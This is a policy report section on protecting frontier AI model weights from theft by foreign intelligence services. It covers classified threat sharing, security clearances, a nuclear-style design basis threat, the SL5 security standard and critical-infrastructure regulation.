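A government agency, or a company that already does classified work, must sponsor anyone who applies for a security clearance. Investigators then look into the applicant's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. In early 2025, a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, and a secret clearance took four or five. An interim clearance can arrive within weeks, but it usually does not give access to the most sensitive intelligence. With rare, limited exceptions, only US citizens qualify.

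A company that wants to do classified work needs a facility clearance. It too needs a sponsor, its most senior managers must hold clearances, and it must appoint a security officer who answers to the government. It needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises. The most sensitive intelligence has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF, a room that officials have inspected for protection against eavesdropping and where phones are banned. An ordinary meeting room is a poor substitute. Frudd describes a court complaint alleging that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in an office that the company often used for confidential meetings, including on its dealings with government.

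The government also applies rules on foreign ownership, control or influence, which cover any foreign interest with the power to affect the company's management in a way that could expose classified information, whether or not it has ever used that power. Applicants must disclose foreign shareholdings of 5 percent or more, foreign directors, foreign debts and heavy reliance on foreign income. For a small stake, a board resolution that excludes the investor from classified matters may be enough. A foreign owner that controls the company may have to hand its voting rights to American proxies. State-backed funds have invested in both leading developers. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, and funds from Singapore and Qatar have invested in Anthropic. Minority stakes like these would not normally prevent a clearance, but they would lead to more questions and a longer review.

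Google already handles classified data, according to Mitch and colleagues, who warn that newer developers may lack the facilities. Staff outside the defence industry mainly get clearances through the Private Sector Clearance Program, in which CISA sponsors people who protect critical infrastructure. A 2010 executive order normally limits these clearances to the secret level, with anything higher decided case by case. Most employers in the program have nowhere to store classified papers, so their cleared staff read them at a government office. AI developers have no infrastructure sector of their own and would have to qualify through another, such as information technology. CISA is also short of staff. It had lost about a third of its workforce in a year, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, published in June 2026.

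The Pentagon runs a separate exchange that gives defence contractors classified and unclassified reports on cyber threats. NSPM-11 offers AI companies help with "personnel vetting", which a company can use to decide whom to trust with its weights. The White House text does not promise security clearances, which let employees read classified material.

### Four routes compared

An agency can share classified threat material with a developer by showing it to a few cleared employees, sending it to a cleared company site, giving executives a one-time briefing, or writing a tear-line, a version that leaves out the source.

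| Route | Speed | Detail | Who may be told | Can the engineers who must act learn why? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Months to set up, then hours or days | High | Named people with a need to know | Only if they are cleared too |
| Cleared company site | Slowest to set up, then the quickest for secret material | High, and staff can reread reports and compare them | The cleared team on the site | Only those on the team |
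| One-time executive briefing | Days to weeks | Whatever officials choose to say, usually with no notes to take away | The people in the room | No |
| Tear-line | Hours to weeks, depending on the review | Often good on what to look for, poor on how officials know | Whoever the release terms allow, often the whole security team | In part |

The one-time briefing has a good precedent. In 2013, after months of attacks on American banks' websites, Reuters reported that the FBI had given temporary clearances to scores of bank executives and security officers and brought them to more than 40 of its offices for a video conference on who was behind the attacks. The FBI could share the information quickly because it did not wait for full background investigations, but the briefing was a single event.

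According to Mitch and colleagues, the main trade-off is that clearances allow closer collaboration, but the people who hold them can share little of what they learn within their own company. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino propose that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) send threat information to industry at several levels of classification. A cleared security chief could then read the full report while engineers worked from the less classified tear-line version.

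Governments can also share classified knowledge with a company by demonstrating an attack. Some government red teams, groups that attack a network in order to test it, use classified intelligence to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers. The company learns how the team got in without seeing the intelligence behind the attack, so uncleared engineers can watch and then fix the fault. Mitch and colleagues cite a CISA team that spent about eight months inside one civilian agency's defences, compared with the two or three months typical of commercial testers. They also report that these teams are short of staff, and they expect developers to hesitate before letting officials into their networks. OpenAI's policy paper *AI in America* similarly suggests that government experts who have seen classified threat intelligence work directly with developers on evaluations and safeguards.

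### A recruit at an unnamed lab

The differences matter most when the threat is a person inside the company. Suppose an informant tells the CIA that a foreign service has recruited somebody at "a big American AI company" but does not know which one. Five developers fit the description. If 400 people at each have access to systems that hold weights, there are 2,000 candidates. The informant also knows that the recruit works on the servers that handle customer requests and was in Vienna in the second week of May. The companies need the warning, but the CIA also needs their staff and travel records to identify the recruit from those details.

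A tear-line might read, "A foreign intelligence service has recruited a technical employee at an American frontier developer." All five companies could act on it the same day by requiring a second approval for access to weights and reviewing recent large transfers. But none would learn whether the recruit was theirs, and the warning would not narrow the list of 2,000 candidates. If it circulated widely, the recruit would probably read it too, and could stop spying until the alarm had passed. Tear-lines are much better suited to warning of outside attacks, such as fake job offers, where it helps if everyone is alert.

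In a one-time briefing, officials could tell the five chief executives which kind of team to look at and ask them to cooperate with the FBI. An executive can release money or records in an afternoon. But an executive who heard the details only once and took no notes may get them wrong, and asking the travel office who was in Vienna would probably reveal the secret.

A cleared security chief could read the whole report at an FBI office. Back at work, the chief could pull everyone's travel records, calling it a routine audit, and find that six people on the relevant team were in Europe that week. The chief would then give the six names to the FBI and tell nobody else.

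While the FBI investigates, the security chief wants to cut the number of people on that team who can reach the weights from 60 to 10. Restricting only the six would disrupt less work, but it would alert the recruit and cast suspicion on five people who had done nothing wrong. The head of engineering says the cut will delay a launch by a month and asks why it is necessary. The security chief is not allowed to answer, so the head of engineering cannot tell whether there is a real emergency or the security department is just being difficult. If the chief executive has no clearance either, they will decide against the security chief without knowing the reason for the cut.

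A cleared site would ease this problem. The security chief, the chief executive, a lawyer and an engineer from another team could discuss the report in the company's own SCIF, design a restriction that looked like a planned upgrade, and return to the report when new evidence arrived. But the company would have to build the room and clear the people long before the informant spoke. Clearance also doesn't guarantee loyalty; Aldrich Ames, for example, spied for Moscow for nine years as a cleared CIA officer.

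A developer without a SCIF can still prepare for classified briefings. It can seek clearances for both the security chief and somebody with authority over budgets and launches. It can give the chief power to impose emergency restrictions for, say, 30 days without stating a reason. Before leaving a briefing, the chief can ask officials for one sentence that uncleared colleagues may hear.

The encryption warning of December 2026 put a real executive in a similar position. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that the company had been briefed on something that was "a big deal", but added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that the government was publicly urging everyone to change their encryption. This gave Prince an advantage that the imaginary security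 chief lacks, because Cloudflare's engineers could see an official reason for the work even if they did not know the secret behind it.

### Whether developers should see classified assessments

Brianna Rosen, who called in December 2026 for developers to receive classified threat assessments, also described what better protection would require. According to Gupta, the work includes isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models. A board asked to approve such a programme has good reason to want better evidence than a television interview.

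The companies asked for this well before the latest reports about their security. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) called for channels to the intelligence agencies and faster security clearances for people in the industry. It also proposed that developers and agencies monitor adversaries together with the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A week later Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, asked the government to give American AI companies classified intelligence on threats such as economic espionage by China. Hersman adds that no existing body has the legal authority, secure computers and highly cleared staff to analyse such material with the companies.

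A classified assessment would be useful mainly for details that settle a choice between defenses. A company that has the resources to rebuild its supply chain or re-examine its staff this year, but not both, would choose better if it knew whether a foreign intelligence service was trying to get in through its suppliers or its staff. A secret document confirming that China wants Anthropic's weights would change little, because the company already says publicly that it cannot stop the most capable states.

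One objection to relying on clearances is that many of the people who would have to act on the intelligence are foreign nationals. The think tank MacroPolo found that about three in five of the leading AI researchers working in the United States in 2022 had earned their first degree in another country. Some have since become citizens, but many could not hold a clearance. A clearance system may therefore leave out the engineer who best understands the affected servers, and colleagues may start to treat those without clearances as suspects. Supporters can reply that classified reports concern security, so a company needs to clear perhaps five or ten people, not hundreds of researchers. That answers most of the objection for a large company, but less of it for a small one, where the only person who knows a system may be a foreign national. A small company would be wiser to rely on tear-lines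 and red teams.

Secrecy also prevents the people burdened by a decision from checking the evidence for it. Intelligence can be wrong. In October 2002, American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but it did not. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter restricting Anthropic's two newest models gave no specifics to explain the decision. A briefing can also effectively become an instruction, because a company may not feel free to ignore secret advice from a powerful agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the NSA's recent efforts to "a secret regulatory regime".

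Companies and officials can partly remedy this. Cleared staff can test a claim against the company's own records, as the security chief did with the travel data, and ask how confident the analysts are and whether a second agency agrees. Officials can set a date for reviewing whether the material still needs to be secret. These steps don't help an engineer who loses access to a project because of a report they will never see, so a company should be slow to punish anyone on secret evidence alone and should prefer measures that apply to a whole team.

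Selected firms might also gain an advantage over their rivals. A developer that knows which attack is coming can spend less on guarding against other attacks and can tell customers that the government trusts it. Lehane requested classified intelligence together with an easier path to government contracts and protection from state laws on frontier model security. A competitor outside the scheme would miss all three. Officials could also withhold briefings from a company they were quarrelling with, a real possibility for Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon.

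This objection is the easiest to answer, because it concerns who gets the information and on what terms. The government could offer the same briefing to every American developer whose models exceed a fixed size, send a tear-line version to the rest, and keep contracts and legal relief out of the arrangement. Lehane's own proposal was open to start-ups as well as large companies. Foreign developers would still be left out, which is hard to avoid when the secrets belong to one country.

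On balance, there are good reasons to give security clearances to a small group at each frontier developer. Clearing them costs little compared with the security programmes they would guide, and an insider case like the one above is very hard to handle without cleared staff. The argument for making classified briefings the main way of warning developers is much weaker, because most of the people who have to do the security work would never hear the reason for it.

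### Whether an agency must warn a target

American intelligence agencies have a formal "duty to warn". A developer that cannot demand a briefing might hope that this duty would require an agency to tell it about a planned theft. The idea of such a duty is decades old, according to FAS's *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015), and James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, set it out in a directive in July 2015. The directive still appears in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list.

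The duty to warn applies when an agency has credible and specific information about an impending threat of intentional killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping. ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, the text of the directive, includes threats where the target is "an institution, place of business, structure, or location". The threat must still be one of violence, so a plan to bomb a staffed data centre would count but a plan to copy the model weights stored there would not. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) raised the question of cyberattacks when the directive came out, and the directive's wording covers them only if they threaten to kill or seriously injure someone. Congress has since legislated on the same process in a section of the United States Code concerned with lethal plots, mainly Iranian ones.

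The directive could still apply if a spy threatened violence to get the weights. Suppose a foreign service threatens to badly hurt an engineer's brother, who lives in their home country, unless the engineer copies a model. If an American agency learned of the threat and it was credible and specific, the brother would be an intended victim, because the directive protects foreigners as well as Americans. The agency would have to consider warning him or whoever was responsible for protecting him. The directive would not require it to tell the developer that the weights were a target.

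An agency may waive its duty to warn, even of a threat to someone's life, if the intended victim already knows, if there is no reasonable way to reach them, or if a warning would unduly endanger sources, methods or operations. Under ODNI's rules, the officer who confirms that a threat is real should not be the one who decides on a waiver. If none of the grounds for a waiver applies, doubtful cases are resolved in favour of warning. The agency must record its reasons and should prepare an unclassified tear-line where it can, but nobody can enforce the duty or these rules in court.

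For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent is an executive order of February 2013. It required agencies to produce unclassified reports that identify the company under threat and to send them to that company quickly. It also called for faster security clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 required agencies to write procedures for passing classified technical warnings to companies with cleared staff. Neither the order nor the act gives a developer a right to a warning.

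The director of national intelligence could extend the 2015 directive to the theft of frontier weights. Limiting the duty to warn to a handful of developers would answer the agencies' objection that foreign services try to steal from thousands of companies, and that warning them all would overwhelm the people who write the warnings. A stronger objection is that agencies would invoke the waiver for sources and methods when a warning would be most useful. They probably would in the Vienna case, at least for the full report. But two officers would first have to review the waiver, consider whether a tear-line would be enough, and record the reason for not warning the company.

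## Who is responsible for defence against a foreign state

Countries do not normally expect private firms to fight foreign governments. If a foreign air force bombed an oil refinery, nobody would blame the owner for having no anti-aircraft guns. Yet a developer at the top of RAND's security scale is supposed to hold off the world's best intelligence services. This is partly because an air force has to cross a border that the state defends, while a hacker abroad can reach a server in California directly and a recruited employee is already inside the building. The state cannot provide defence inside the company without running its network.

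### What a firm can do and what only a state can do

| Who acts | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The firm alone | Limiting access to weights, encrypting them, watching for large transfers, fixing its own software | It owns the systems and employs the staff |
| The firm with government help | Checking staff for ties to foreign intelligence services, testing defences against a state's methods, finding tampered hardware | Agencies have the knowledge, but only the firm can let them in |
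| The state alone | Spying on foreign services, prosecuting or expelling spies, imposing sanctions, retaliating | Firms lack the legal power |

American law forbids a company from breaking into an attacker's computers, even to delete its own stolen file. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects companies to need help from their state's intelligence and security agencies, especially against the strongest attackers (SL5 and the upper end of SL4).

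The state's use of prosecution and diplomacy has a mixed record. Prosecutors could convict the Google engineer Linwei Ding because he was in the United States. In 2014 they charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but none has stood trial. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. The security company FireEye then reported far fewer Chinese break-ins, though the decline had begun a year earlier. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement. It also did not cover espionage for national security, which is how a state would probably describe the theft of a frontier model. Deterrence may reduce the number of attempts, but developers cannot rely on it.

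### The nuclear industry's answer

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, had to decide how strong an attacker a private company should be able to defeat. It describes that attacker in a "design basis threat", and each plant must build defences strong enough to defeat it.

The public description of the attackers is in eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, the current section 73.1 of the NRC's regulations. They are well trained, willing to kill or die, and know which equipment to destroy. They may attack in several groups through several entrances, with silenced automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles. An insider may help them by passing on information, or by disabling alarms and joining the fight. The rule also lists an internal threat, truck bombs, boat bombs and cyber attack.

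One version of the threat covers sabotage and applies to reactors. A second, worded almost identically, covers theft and applies to plants with enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium to need the strictest protection. Only two such plants, in Virginia and Tennessee, operate under NRC licences. They resemble a frontier developer more closely than reactors do, because the danger lies in what a thief could do with the material elsewhere.

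The public rule omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bombs. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), these details are in separate documents that draw largely on intelligence, and only cleared people with a need to know may read them. The NRC reviews the threat with the intelligence and law enforcement agencies. It can then revise the confidential documents without changing the public rule, as long as the revision stays within the rule's wording. A plant thus receives officials' conclusions from secret reports as a requirement, without having to see the reports.

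When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the threat that nuclear plants must prepare for, it considers what private guards can reasonably handle as well as what attackers might do. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), in April 2003, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for "the largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should have to face under existing law. It did not require plants to withstand attack by aircraft, because it argued that airports and airlines were the best place to stop one. The advocacy group Public Citizen challenged the final rule in court, arguing that the NRC should not base the threat on what private guards can reasonably handle. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009.

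GAO, the audit office of Congress, partly supported Public Citizen's complaint. In 2006 it found that the NRC's specialists had followed a generally logical process but had changed some recommendations after the industry objected to including certain weapons. NRC officials said they made the changes because of further analysis of intelligence. GAO concluded that the process still made it look as though the industry's view of what was feasible had influenced how the NRC defined the threat. At GAO's suggestion, the NRC gave the job of collecting the industry's comments to a different office from the one that assesses the threat.

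A second, older rule, section 50.13, exempts applicants for a reactor licence from having to include measures specifically to protect against attacks, including sabotage, by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) reproduces the rule.

Read literally, this exemption could cancel much of the design basis threat, because a foreign terrorist is also an enemy. The NRC read it narrowly. According to GAO, the commission explained in 2007 that the rule had responded to concerns about Cuba and was directed at attacks that typically only a foreign military could carry out. Whether the exemption applies therefore depends mainly on the kind of force used. A plant presumably has to stop a small armed team whoever sent it, while the armed forces are responsible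 for defending against missiles and bombers.

### How the NRC tests the plants

The NRC stages mock attacks at each plant every three years. Inspectors first study the site and rehearse attacks on a model of it. They then write scenarios aimed at the plant's weak points, with advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command. A mock adversary force with simulated weapons tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. One group of guards takes part while another continues to protect the plant.

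The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives results for 33 exercises in 2025. The defence was effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. Between 2018 and 2025, the defence was ineffective in eight exercises, with no more than two in any year. The NRC rated every resulting finding as having very low security significance, even though the plants had failed to carry out their defence plans effectively.

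The 91 percent success rate is reassuring only about the kind of attacker described in the rule, and only when the guards know an attack is coming. At one exercise that GAO observed, the guards may even have learned details of the planned attack beforehand. These exercises are still a far more demanding test than having an inspector read a security policy, and AI developers have no official equivalent.

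The plants have more difficulty with computer security. A separate rule requires them to provide "high assurance" that their digital systems are protected against cyber attack. In 2025 inspectors completed 26 cybersecurity inspections, which produced 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants. Nearly all the findings were minor, and the NRC expects the number to fall as the plants' programmes mature. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026) made nine recommendations for improving these inspections. Despite decades of close security regulation, the nuclear industry has had most difficulty with cyber attacks, the type of attack that matters most to AI developers.

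The mock attacks will soon become less independent. In April 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to switch, after the 2026–2028 cycle, to observing a single exercise that each plant runs itself. The commission's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) defends the wider overhaul as a way to concentrate on the most important issues with about half the previous resources. Edwin Lyman, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), compared the future exercises to professional wrestling and said that the industry's trade association had pushed for years to replace the inspections with self-inspections. Lyman's group is a long-standing critic of the industry, but his objection is a good one, because a company that plans the attack on its own site has little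 reason to look for the attack that would succeed.

### A design basis threat for model weights

A regulator could describe an attacker targeting model weights in a similar way. The following hypothetical version uses RAND's fourth class of attacker, roughly 100 skilled people working for a year with $10 million and a state's infrastructure.

| Element | Public rule | Confidential document |
|---|---|---|
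| Outside team | About 100 people, one year, $10 million | Groups to prepare for and their usual methods |
| Software flaws | Several that the software's maker does not know about | Types of product in which to expect them |
| Insider | One employee with legitimate access to weights | How foreign services approach and pressure staff |
| Suppliers | One compromised supplier of hardware or software | Suppliers and shipping routes of most concern |
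| Physical access | Covert entry and eavesdropping | Equipment that the attackers may carry |
| AI | Agents as capable as the best public models | Capabilities that agencies have seen in use |

A developer would then have to show that its defences could stop this attacker, but it could choose which defences to use. The description would also settle questions that developers now decide for themselves, such as whether they must plan for an insider who already has access.

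The intelligence agencies know most about the attackers, so they would have to supply the facts. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) argues that regulators and standard-setters may be able to write effective AI security requirements by drawing on the national security community's expertise, some of it classified. But an agency has little reason to avoid exaggerating the threat if developers pay for the defences, and the developers have a strong incentive to play it down. A sensible arrangement would follow GAO's advice, with the agencies assessing the attackers, a separate office hearing from the companies, and a regulator deciding how much of the threat the companies must handle.

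Officials would need to update the two halves of the description at different intervals. Hackers change their methods within months, so officials might review the confidential document twice a year. The specified size of the attacker has to stay the same for longer, because a developer may need years to construct a shielded building or obtain chips with new security features. If a regulator raised that size from 100 people to 1,000 with six months' notice, no company could build the required defences in time.

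### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear material is easier to keep track of than model weights. Nuclear plants weigh and count their material, so a large theft leaves a shortage that somebody can find, and the police can try to recover what is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never learn that its defence failed. If a year passes without a known theft, neither the developer nor the regulator can conclude that none occurred.

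Attackers must go to a nuclear plant in person, and will probably die or go to prison if they fail, while a hacker abroad can try again the next day. If each attempt had a 6 percent chance of success, as the defenders' two failures in 33 exercises suggest, 20 independent attempts would have about a 70 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because defenders learn from those they notice, but a failure rate that is acceptable for a reactor could still be too high for a server.

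The largest difference between reactors and frontier developers is the kind of attack they face from foreign states. A military attack on an American reactor would be an act of war, which the armed forces exist to deter and fight. Frontier developers ordinarily face foreign intelligence services. Espionage is constant in peacetime, and governments rarely answer it with force because they all practise it. If Congress copied the 1967 exemption word for word, it could excuse developers from defending against these services, which are the attackers that matter most.

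The NRC's narrower reading suits AI developers better. Developers could be responsible for stopping all attacks up to and including the standard operations of leading intelligence services, which corresponds to SL4. The state would take the lead against the few operations that only a top-priority national effort could mount. OpenAI and Anthropic would still have to improve their security a great deal, since they are reportedly at or just below SL3.

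### What the highest level would take

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed plan for going further. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, whose technical track of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft adds to an existing catalogue of US government security controls. It covers ten families of controls, from access control to supply chains, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

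The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people who are years ahead of public expertise and spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation. To stop such an attacker, the developer would disconnect the network that holds its best models from all outside networks. Inside that network, the weights would be kept in smaller "weight enclaves", each within a single building. Only code that had passed testing and been cryptographically signed could run there, so researchers could not write a quick experiment and run it immediately.

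A physical limit on outgoing data would protect the weights even if the other defences failed. If an enclave could send out only one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days of uninterrupted transfer to steal two terabytes of weights. Larger transfers between enclaves would have to travel on encrypted disks. The draft acknowledges that the limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because the sites need to exchange large amounts of data during training.

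The buildings would follow the government's rules for SCIFs, the secure rooms where it handles intelligence, with shielding against stray radio signals and double-door entrances that stop anyone from following a colleague in. Two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Staff would fall into five tiers, and those in the top tier would be checked again every 13 months. The AI chips would have to protect the weights even from the computers that host them. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips do not meet this requirement, and warn that a developer must negotiate such features before the manufacturer finishes the design.

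Some of these problems may not have a solution yet. The draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for material designed to corrupt a model, but acknowledges that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated attackers. It also leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against the most capable states, and whether a private company can vet its own staff well enough.

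The design also prevents a developer from serving customers over the internet, because the model sits on a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a developer whose AI does most of the company's research, so that the company earns more by using the model to improve the next one than by serving the public. Until AI can do that, a company that moved its best model into such a network would give up the revenue from selling it.

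In an essay for the American think tank IFP, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, argues that the government should share the work of defence with developers. Nevo proposes a two-to-three-year national sprint led from the White House. The NSA would help developers audit their code, and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA would develop ways to replace insecure software. The Commerce Department would trace AI hardware from factory to data centre, including the shipping routes on which someone might tamper with it.

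The most expensive part is a government-owned data centre, run with private partners like the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Officials would begin with a feasibility study and small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also hold models that turned out, after training, to need more protection than their developer could give. A full-scale centre would cost tens of billions of dollars.

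Nevo presents the sprint as a way to create options without slowing AI development, since nobody would have to use the new tools at once. That makes it easier to support, and public money is a reasonable way to pay for protection that mostly benefits outsiders. But the tools offer no protection unless developers use them. When the data centre opened, developers would still have the same reasons to avoid slow and costly security, unless the government required or paid them to use it.

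### Test attacks, staff vetting and supply chains

Nevo wants the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. Their teams would use undisclosed software flaws, break into buildings, deceive employees and sometimes start with a real employee's credentials.

The government's test teams are already short of staff, and the CISA test described earlier took eight months. Testing five developers quarterly would mean 20 tests a year, which at eight months each would keep about 13 teams busy at all times. Shorter tests would need fewer teams but would give each team less time to hide and explore the way a real spy would. Agencies would also hesitate to use the best undisclosed security flaws they know of, since each test would reveal them to the company.

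Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the government's attackers work openly alongside the company's defenders. The defenders see each technique as the attackers use it and adjust their alarms. This is less realistic than a surprise attack, but it would suit a developer that is nervous about letting officials into its network. The government already offers free tests to defence contractors and critical infrastructure companies, and could extend them to frontier developers.

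The government has records useful for vetting staff that a company cannot lawfully obtain. Mitch and colleagues describe two alternatives to a full security clearance. Officials could investigate an employee and share the findings, and the company would then decide what access to allow. This could work for foreign nationals, but would require new legal authority. More simply, the company could submit names and receive a pass or fail for categories such as ties to a foreign intelligence service. A similar check at chemical plants found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

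Spies are harder to find than people on a terrorist watchlist, because a foreign service can choose recruits with clean records or approach employees after they are hired. Suppose two of a developer's 2,000 employees are spies, and vetting catches half the spies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag one spy and about 20 innocent people, many of whom may just have relatives abroad. A flag therefore justifies further investigation but not dismissal, and passing the check does not justify letting someone copy the weights alone. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly require two people to approve critical operations on the weights, however well the company has vetted them.

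The government's advantage in supply chain security is knowledge. A developer can test a sample of its chips and buy from several manufacturers, but it cannot easily discover that a foreign service has recruited someone at a factory or freight company. An intelligence agency might already know. Even a short confidential list of suppliers to avoid could save a developer months of checking.

### If the sceptics are right

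Some security experts, including several whom RAND interviewed, doubt that any usable system can withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. An attacker needs only one route that the defender has failed to close. Nevo is more hopeful about the future but says that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an operation. Intelligence agencies' own losses support these doubts. In 2016 and 2017, outsiders published hacking tools that belonged to the NSA and the CIA, even though both agencies had cleared staff and closed networks. These cases show that the measures in the SL5 draft offer no guarantee, though not that defence always fails, since secrets that stay safe aren't reported.

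Even if the sceptics are right about the strongest attackers, a security duty would still protect weights from everyone else, including criminal gangs and weaker states. It would also make theft harder for the strongest attackers. A leading state can give top priority to only a few operations, so if stealing the weights requires one of them, the state must give up another important target.

Defences that delay a theft are also valuable, even if they eventually fail. If a model keeps its developer ahead of foreign rivals for 12 months, delaying the theft of its weights from month two to month eight reduces the thief's gain from ten months of that advantage to four.

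A legal duty could not make a company defeat an attacker that nobody can defeat. A regulator that required this would have to leave the rule unenforced, punish companies for unavoidable failures, or understate the threat in its official description until companies could comply. GAO's criticism of the NRC suggests that regulators would be tempted to do the last. The weakened rule might do harm if officials took compliance as proof that a dangerous model was safe from theft.

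If the theft of a model by a leading state would be intolerable, the government would have to decide whether anyone should train it and where. The government could require an isolated facility, take charge of protecting the model, or ask the developer to wait. It would have to choose well before training began, because a suitable building takes years to construct and a stolen copy cannot be recovered.

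## Security rules for power, chemicals, pipelines and defence contractors

The American government also regulates security in industries that need no nuclear licence. Power companies, chemical plants, pipeline operators and defence contractors have all come under binding rules since 2001, in most cases after an incident. Like AI developers, they are private companies, and much of the harm from an attack on them would fall on other people.

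### Whether AI developers are critical infrastructure

The US government defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems so vital that their "incapacitation or destruction" would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*. It recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including energy, chemicals and information technology, but AI is not one of them.

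The definition fits a power station better than a file of weights because it concerns what happens when a system stops working, and a developer whose weights have been copied can keep serving its customers. The service might qualify one day if hospitals and banks came to depend on a single company's model. But protecting a service from an outage requires different measures from protecting a file from theft. Keeping copies of the weights in several data centres helps during an outage but creates more places from which they could be stolen.

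Britain added data centres to its list of critical national infrastructure in September 2024 and introduced a bill in November 2025 to put security duties on the larger ones. These measures cover buildings where weights may be stored but do not single out the companies that train the models.

In the European Union, a listing carries binding duties. Under the NIS2 directive of 2022, medium-sized and large companies in the listed sectors must manage their cyber risks and give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours. The sectors include cloud computing and data centres but not AI development as such. Google is therefore covered as a cloud provider, while a company that only trains models and sells access to them could argue that it is not. (The AI Act's separate security duty applies either way.)

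In the United States, a listing mainly creates duties for the government. Each sector has a lead agency, which must help companies understand threats, recommend protective measures and give them access to sharing schemes. It must also coordinate with the director of national intelligence to help identify what intelligence the companies need. A frontier developer would find that last duty useful, given complaints that agencies send companies material they cannot use.

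Listing a sector as critical infrastructure does not require American companies in it to secure anything. Chemicals are still one of the 16 listed sectors, although the main security rules for chemical plants lapsed in 2023. Listing also does not guarantee much government attention. GAO counted 52 active CISA staff working on chemical security in September 2025, down from 214 a year earlier, and companies said they no longer knew whom to call.

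### Electricity after the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Power lines had sagged into trees, and a software fault had hidden the problem from the operators. After a blackout in 1965, the industry had set up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), but its standards were voluntary. Some companies did not fully follow them, according to Mitch and colleagues, and NERC asked Congress for the power to enforce them, which Congress granted in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

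The power industry asked for regulation, which makes sense because utilities share one grid. A careless company can black out its neighbours, so a careful one gains if every company has to meet the same standard.

Under the act, NERC drafts the standards with the power companies, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. Approved standards are binding. The security standards cover matters such as who may log in to control systems, how quickly companies must fix software flaws and how they must protect important substations. Auditors visit the main grid operators about every three years, and fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 one utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations.

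FERC approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards in January 2008, more than four years after the blackout. The standards let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and in 2009 NERC's security chief reported that fewer than a third of surveyed companies had identified even one. Later versions replaced this judgment with fixed criteria, such as the output of a power station. AI developers are in a similar position today when they decide for themselves which models are dangerous enough to need stronger protection.

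The industry's role in drafting the standards may also have kept them modest. A 2019 GAO review, cited by Mitch and colleagues, found that the standards did not fully cover the practices recommended in leading federal guidance.

Power companies get threat information through the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center. NERC runs the center but keeps it separate from its enforcement staff, so that a company can report an intrusion without giving evidence to its auditors.

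The centre also manages CRISP, a monitoring programme that lets utilities benefit from classified intelligence without seeing it. A utility places a sensor at the edge of its network to send data about the traffic to a Department of Energy laboratory, where cleared analysts compare it with public and classified signs of foreign hacking. If something matches, the utility receives a warning it can act on.

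A similar arrangement could help a frontier developer whose engineers mostly lack security clearances. The government laboratory might recognise a server that a foreign intelligence service uses to receive stolen files, even if the developer had never heard of it. But a sensor at the edge of the network would not detect an employee carrying a disk out of the building. The developer would also have to let the laboratory see a lot about its traffic, which might worry its customers.

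### A chemical programme that Congress let lapse

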